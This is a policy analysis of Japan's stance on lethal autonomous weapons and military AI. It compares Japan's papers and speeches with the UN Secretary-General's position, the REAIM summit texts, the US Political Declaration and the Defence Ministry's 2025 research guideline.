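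The need for wide participation is also compatible with a treaty. Finland, as Automated Decision Research notes, also wanted an instrument that included the countries making and using such weapons, but it would accept either a political or a legal text. It later voted for the paragraph on future negotiations, while Japan abstained. Read literally, Japan's sentence does not exclude a treaty either, since a protocol that every major power accepted would be both effective and binding. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that governments weigh many considerations that they rarely express in the talks, so the debate can falsely appear to be a simple choice for or against a treaty.

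Japan and the Secretary-General mostly agree on which weapons to prohibit. They differ most over weapons that target people. He called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed", whereas Japan would limit the types of target without excluding people. The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose behaviour users cannot predict, while Japan treats predictability as something to improve.

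Their main disagreement is about legal form, where Japan's position has a gap. Japan says the international community should not permit lethal systems that operate without human involvement, but concedes that IHL does not mention human involvement. A government wanting to build one could argue that existing law allows it if the system can distinguish civilians from combatants. Japan could answer that complying with IHL requires human involvement, but its phrase "at least in the present moment" would weaken that answer. A binding rule on human involvement would settle the question for the states that accepted it.

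Farge reported that the CCW's parties extended their talks to 2028, missing the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a treaty. Japan can take this as confirmation that the deadline was unrealistic, but negotiating by consensus has not yet produced the effective rules Japan wants. The Review Conference formally approved the GGE's elements, according to 日本時事新聞, but these do not prohibit systems that operate without human involvement.

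### Military AI other than autonomous weapons

In the 2025 paper, Japan focuses more on using AI well than on prohibiting any of it. Japan expects AI to make operations more precise, speed up the analysis of information, reduce human error and save labour. It names misuse, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict as risks, and wants to prevent AI from helping anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. It welcomes the 2022 promise by the United States, the United Kingdom and France to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and calls on other nuclear powers to do the same. Seven months later, Japan abstained when the First Committee voted on the resolution demanding such control.

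The paper describes the basic policy on AI that the Defence Ministry published in July 2024. The ministry chose seven fields for AI: detecting and identifying targets, collecting and analysing intelligence, command and control, logistics, unmanned assets, cyber security, and administrative work. Under the policy, AI supports human decisions, and human involvement is essential whenever the ministry applies AI. This principle is broader than the 2024 paper's ban on fully autonomous lethal systems because it applies to logistics programs as well as weapons. But the ministry can revise this national policy, and it chose the seven fields in light of AI's current capabilities and limitations.

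To reduce the risks, the ministry refers to seven concepts from Japan's guidelines for businesses that use AI, including safety, fairness, transparency and accountability. These are a reasonable starting point, but a company's duty to be fair to customers gives little guidance to an officer choosing a target. The paper does not discuss automation bias, although the draft articles that Japan co-sponsored list reducing it as a possible precaution. An officer who approves suggestions out of habit could formally comply with the policy without exercising any judgment.

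Japan regards transparency as a confidence-building measure, one that makes governments less likely to misread each other's intentions. If a neighbour knows that Japan uses an AI system to sort radar images and that an officer decides what to do next, it has less reason to fear an automatic attack. Publishing the seven fields is a modest example of this transparency. Japan also proposes exchanging good practices and helping other countries build expertise, but it does not propose reporting duties or inspections. In its 2024 paper, Japan noted that each country needs to keep some information secret.

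Japan wants to keep the debate on military AI separate from the one on LAWS, but hopes that each will strengthen the other. It said in 2024 that armed forces already use AI lawfully for many purposes, such as decision support, so prohibitions should be discussed in the LAWS debate. In 2025 it endorsed the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration as the way forward for other military AI. The separation makes sense for AI used in managing spare parts and office work, but less so for target detection, command and control and unmanned assets. A target-detection program on an armed drone would be part of an autonomous weapon if the drone could fire without approval, but the same program would come under the looser principles for military AI if an officer had to approve each shot.

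### Later statements

Japan has not changed either position in any later submission or statement published by early December 2026. In a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting in November 2025, it again asked for "effective rules" under the convention. At an informal UN exchange on military AI in June 2026, Ambassador Ichikawa Tomiko repeated the main points of the 2025 paper, including the Defence Ministry's principle that AI should support human decisions (*Statement by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026). In September, Ichikawa praised the GGE's report and promised to "spare no efforts towards formulating universal rules on LAWS".

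None of these texts repeats the phrase "not legal bindingness". The omission would leave Japan room to accept a binding protocol if the major powers did, but it is weak evidence of a change in position. Umetsu (2024), in *General statement*, also left the phrase out when he addressed the GGE for Japan only three months after the 2024 paper. 日本時事新聞 found no published statement by Japan from the Review Conference. The newspaper considers Japan's position reasonable, but wants the government to tell the public before the GGE meets in March 2027 whether it still holds it and which states it wants the rules to include.

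## What did Japan endorse at the REAIM summits and in the US Political Declaration?

Japan has endorsed all three REAIM texts and the US-led Political Declaration. None of the four is legally binding. The REAIM texts mostly invite governments, companies and researchers to adopt good practices, whereas states that endorse the Declaration say they "will" apply ten measures in their own armed forces. The best evidence of whether the texts have changed anything in Japan is a guideline the Defence Ministry wrote for its weapons research in 2025.

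### The Hague, 2023: the Call to Action

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Government of the Netherlands (2023), about 2,000 delegates from governments, businesses, universities and civil society attended.

The 2023 REAIM summit produced a Call to Action with 25 points, most of them too general to break. Its supporters recognise, for example, that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause harm if it adopts AI before testing it properly. They come closest to a promise when they say they will try to keep people answerable for decisions armed forces make with the help of AI. They want military personnel to understand the limits of the systems they use, and human oversight to allow for how little time people may have. They also invite states to write national frameworks and principles for military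 AI. Japan did so in July 2024 with the Defence Ministry's basic policy, though it might well have written one without the invitation.

The Call to Action does not mention nuclear weapons or autonomous weapons, and it does not refer to IHL by name. The United States and China endorsed it. According to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, human rights experts objected that the Call to Action was not binding and did not address concerns such as AI-guided drones.

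Counts of the supporters differ. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), spoke of more than 60 countries in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states, including Japan.

### Seoul, 2024: the Blueprint for Action

Representatives of over 90 states met in Seoul on 10 September 2024, and 61 states supported the outcome, according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), citing a document from the same day, names Japan among the 61. Who represented Japan at the REAIM summits, and what they said, is unconfirmed.

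The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) is more specific than the Call to Action. It singles out AI-enabled weapons, decision support for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations as uses that may need particular attention. Endorsing states agree that people should stay appropriately involved in the use of military AI, including through human judgment and control over the use of force. They also agree that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. But the word "commit" appears only three times in the 20 points, twice about further dialogue and once about helping countries build expertise.

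The Blueprint describes human control and involvement as "especially crucial" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" extends the principle beyond the launch order to the analysis of warning data. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, this passage was the main reason China rejected the Blueprint.

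Japan therefore endorsed human control over nuclear weapons 14 months before it abstained on the UN resolution about AI in nuclear command. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the Blueprint, whose wording closely follows the promise they and France made in 2022. The UN resolution is similar in principle, but the United States opposed it. This supports the view that Japan abstained because of its relations with the nuclear powers, not because it doubted the principle.

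Japan's April 2025 paper for the Secretary-General repeats two points from the Blueprint in almost the same words. In the Japanese version, Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament asks for a flexible, balanced and realistic approach to governing military AI, and argues that work on responsible use can proceed alongside research and innovation without hampering them. These are the points most likely to reassure a government wary of regulation. Japan may have copied them, or it may have argued for them while states were drafting the Blueprint.

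### A Coruña, 2026: Pathways to Action

Support had shrunk by the third summit, which Spain held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed Pathways to Action on the closing day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements. The undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 countries, including Japan. It is unconfirmed whether Japan signed at the summit or was among the ten or so countries that joined afterwards. If it joined late, it may have hesitated to sign without the United States.

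Japan endorsed the text, but its main ally, the United States, did not, and neither did China. Spain's list includes every other G7 member, Australia and South Korea. It does not include Poland, Estonia, Latvia or Lithuania, which are close to the United States and had sponsored the draft articles on autonomous weapons with Japan.

The organisers wanted this summit to turn the earlier principles into procedures. Suppose a navy wants software that recognises hostile boats in drone footage and passes their positions to a missile crew. If the navy followed the recommendations of REAIM, it would:

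- involve relevant personnel in developing and testing the software, and link it to the particular uses for which it had passed the tests;
- consider the legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update that assessment as conditions changed;
- conduct a legal review if the software enabled a weapon or a method of warfare;
- train operators and commanders, with a period of familiarisation before they used the software in operations;
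- keep records that would let investigators find out why the software had mistaken a fishing boat for a target.

Pathways to Action also encourages governments to appoint a national coordinator, such as a chief responsible AI officer. To build confidence, governments could share their methods for legal reviews, explore visits to each other's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Visits would go further than the exchanges of good practice that Japan had proposed to the Secretary-General. But many of the recommendations are only to "consider" or "encourage" something, and those on sharing information and on visits apply only where consistent with national security, so a government could endorse the text and do little.

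The 2026 text omits the nuclear passage. The Global Commission on REAIM, a body with a mandate from the Dutch government, had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That cannot fully explain the omission, since the United States and the United Kingdom had accepted the passage in Seoul. China did not support the 2026 text even without the passage.

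According to RSIS, the A Coruña summit ended with no indication of whether another would follow in 2027, and states also left out the commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

### The two versions of the Political Declaration

The US State Department released the first version of its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* on 16 February 2023, during the summit in The Hague, and a revised version in November. InnovationAus' *Australia joins US-led push for military AI norms* reported that Australia and 30 other countries joined the Declaration early that month. By mid-November, The Japan Times counted 45 endorsing countries, including Japan.

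The February version had twelve measures, and the November version has ten. The revision removed a measure that called on states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also weakened a measure on personnel, which had called for appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment, and now calls only for appropriate care. Japan calls for both of the removed elements in its own statements. In other respects the revision broadened the text. The opening of the February version mentioned only IHL, whereas the November version requires compliance with applicable international law in general. The November version also covers autonomous functions, such as the steering of a vehicle that people otherwise control, and not only autonomous systems.

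Three of the ten measures in the final text from the US State Department concern organisation and law. Under these measures, armed forces should adopt the principles, take steps such as legal reviews to ensure lawful use, and have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications". These are not limited to weapons, so a program that ranks targets for a commander would probably count.

Five measures deal with design and testing, and they are the most demanding for a defence ministry. Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and the military should test it for those uses throughout its life. A program that passed its tests on warships in daylight would need new tests before being used at night or on trucks. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the military should monitor it to make sure its critical safety features still work. Defence staff should be able to audit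 the data and methods behind each system, which may be difficult if a supplier treats them as trade secrets. The military should also reduce unintended bias and be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An underwater drone out of radio contact, for example, might need a built-in way to shut itself down.

Under the remaining two measures, personnel should take appropriate care, and those who use AI or approve its use should have enough training to judge its output and reduce the risk of automation bias. Japan did not discuss automation bias in its 2025 paper, but it had already accepted the training measure by endorsing the Declaration.

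Each measure is worded as something states "should" do. The six pledges that follow are worded more strongly. The endorsing states "will" implement the measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they are implementing them. They also promise to keep discussing military AI with each other and to promote the measures elsewhere. The Declaration lets each state decide what information is appropriate to release and does not provide for inspections.

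### Ishikane's speech

Japan gave its reasons on 13 November 2023, at an event US officials convened for the Declaration. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador ISHIKANE Kimihiro*, Ishikane (2023), Japan's permanent representative to the United Nations, expected much the same benefits from military AI as Japan later listed in its 2025 paper. He particularly welcomed the Declaration's affirmation that states are responsible and accountable for the AI they deploy.

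Ishikane then set out three priorities:

- AI should be "human-centric", meaning that it should raise human capabilities without controlling people.
- States should understand the technology and manage its risks throughout a weapon's life, which includes training the people who use or oversee it.
- Governments should involve other groups, especially the developers of AI.

He called the Declaration "fully aligned" with these priorities. This is accurate for risk management, the subject of most of the ten measures. It is less accurate for the involvement of developers, since the Declaration is an agreement among governments and none of its measures concern industry. The REAIM texts fit that priority better because they invite companies and universities to take part. The human-centric principle has some basis in the Declaration's call for a responsible human chain of command, but the revision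 had removed the Declaration's most direct reference to human judgment.

Ishikane also welcomed the American, British and French promise on nuclear weapons, as Japan did again in 2025. But he did not mention that the Declaration no longer included a measure on human control over nuclear weapons.

He ended by saying that Japan "fully endorses" the Declaration and would contribute to its implementation and to further norms based on it. Japan could implement the Declaration on its own, but it needed the other endorsing states to develop further norms.

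### What has endorsement changed?

The endorsing states had a process for that joint work for about a year. On 19 and 20 March 2024, the State Department hosted their first plenary meeting, with 161 participants from 60 countries. According to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a note from the American law firm Akin, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration by then. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States.

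Just Security reports that the process stopped after the US administration changed in 2025. A January 2026 US strategy for military AI mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use" of the technology. The endorsing states can still apply the ten measures at home, but they no longer have the meetings where they were to compare practices and agree on new measures.

Japan continued to support the Declaration. On 4 April 2025, its deputy permanent representative expressed support for both REAIM and the Declaration at an informal meeting of the UN Security Council (Mikanagi, 2025, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro*). Japan repeated this support in its paper for the Secretary-General a week later.

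The clearest effect inside Japan was the Defence Ministry's June 2025 guideline for research and development on AI-equipped defence systems. The ministry says in its English summary, *The Significance of Establishing Guidelines for Responsible AI Application* (2025), that this work must comply with the law and be consistent with international discussions, particularly those on LAWS and the Political Declaration. The ministry had promised such guidelines in its July 2024 policy, where it said it would consider how Japan should implement a series of commitments. It also wants to make the rules more predictable for its research partners.

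The guideline has three steps. Officials first classify a system as high-risk if the AI's output affects functions with destructive capabilities, and as low-risk otherwise. A high-risk project then goes through a legal and policy review, which checks that it complies with international and domestic law and is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". The third step is a technical review of how the project manages its risks. Low-risk projects need only a self-assessment.

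The classification can be hard to apply to one of the ministry's own projects, a system of unmanned ground vehicles that would carry supplies, evacuate patients, gather information and destroy enemy vehicles. Software that steers a supply vehicle would be low-risk, and software that aims a weapon would be high-risk. Software that only spots enemy vehicles is harder to classify because it fires nothing itself but may determine what another vehicle or a soldier fires at. If officials read "affects" narrowly, such software could avoid both reviews.

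Many of the guideline's requirements resemble the Declaration's measures, although the ministry does not pair them up in its summary:

| Measure in the Declaration | Closest part of the guideline |
|---|---|
| Legal reviews and other steps to ensure lawful use | Legal and policy review |
| Senior oversight of high-consequence applications | Closer review of systems that affect destructive functions |
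| Less unintended bias | Fairness |
| Data and methods that defence staff can audit | Verifiability and transparency |
| Personnel who understand the system's limits | Operators' appropriate understanding |
| Testing throughout the system's life | Reliability and validity |
| Safeguards against failure, such as deactivation | Safety |

The Declaration contains no equivalent to Japan's ban on weapons without human involvement. Japan had announced the ban in its 2024 paper on LAWS, and the guideline makes compliance with it a condition for research projects.

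Critics of non-binding texts point out that nobody checks whether governments follow them. The Japan Times (2024) reported that over a third of the countries at the Seoul summit declined to back the Blueprint, and that experts warned there was no guarantee its supporters would follow it. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argues that the Blueprint will achieve little unless countries commit resources to carrying it out. Both points apply to the Declaration too. Japan's neighbours cannot verify that a drone has passed its legal review, and the American change of policy shows that a government can easily lose interest in principles it wrote.

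Defenders of these texts usually reply that they work through national rules. Japan's guideline is good evidence for this, because it names the Declaration as a standard and gives reviewers a procedure for applying it. It is weaker evidence that the Declaration caused the rules, since the ministry was already using Japan's AI guidelines for businesses and might have written similar rules anyway. The summary does not mention REAIM, which makes it harder to credit the summits with any effect.

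The guideline also covers only research and development, whereas Japan promised to apply the Declaration's measures to deployment and use as well. Automation bias is a risk during use, when an officer approves targets on the advice of software. The guideline can require developers to help operators understand a system, but it does not set how long an officer must take before approving an attack.
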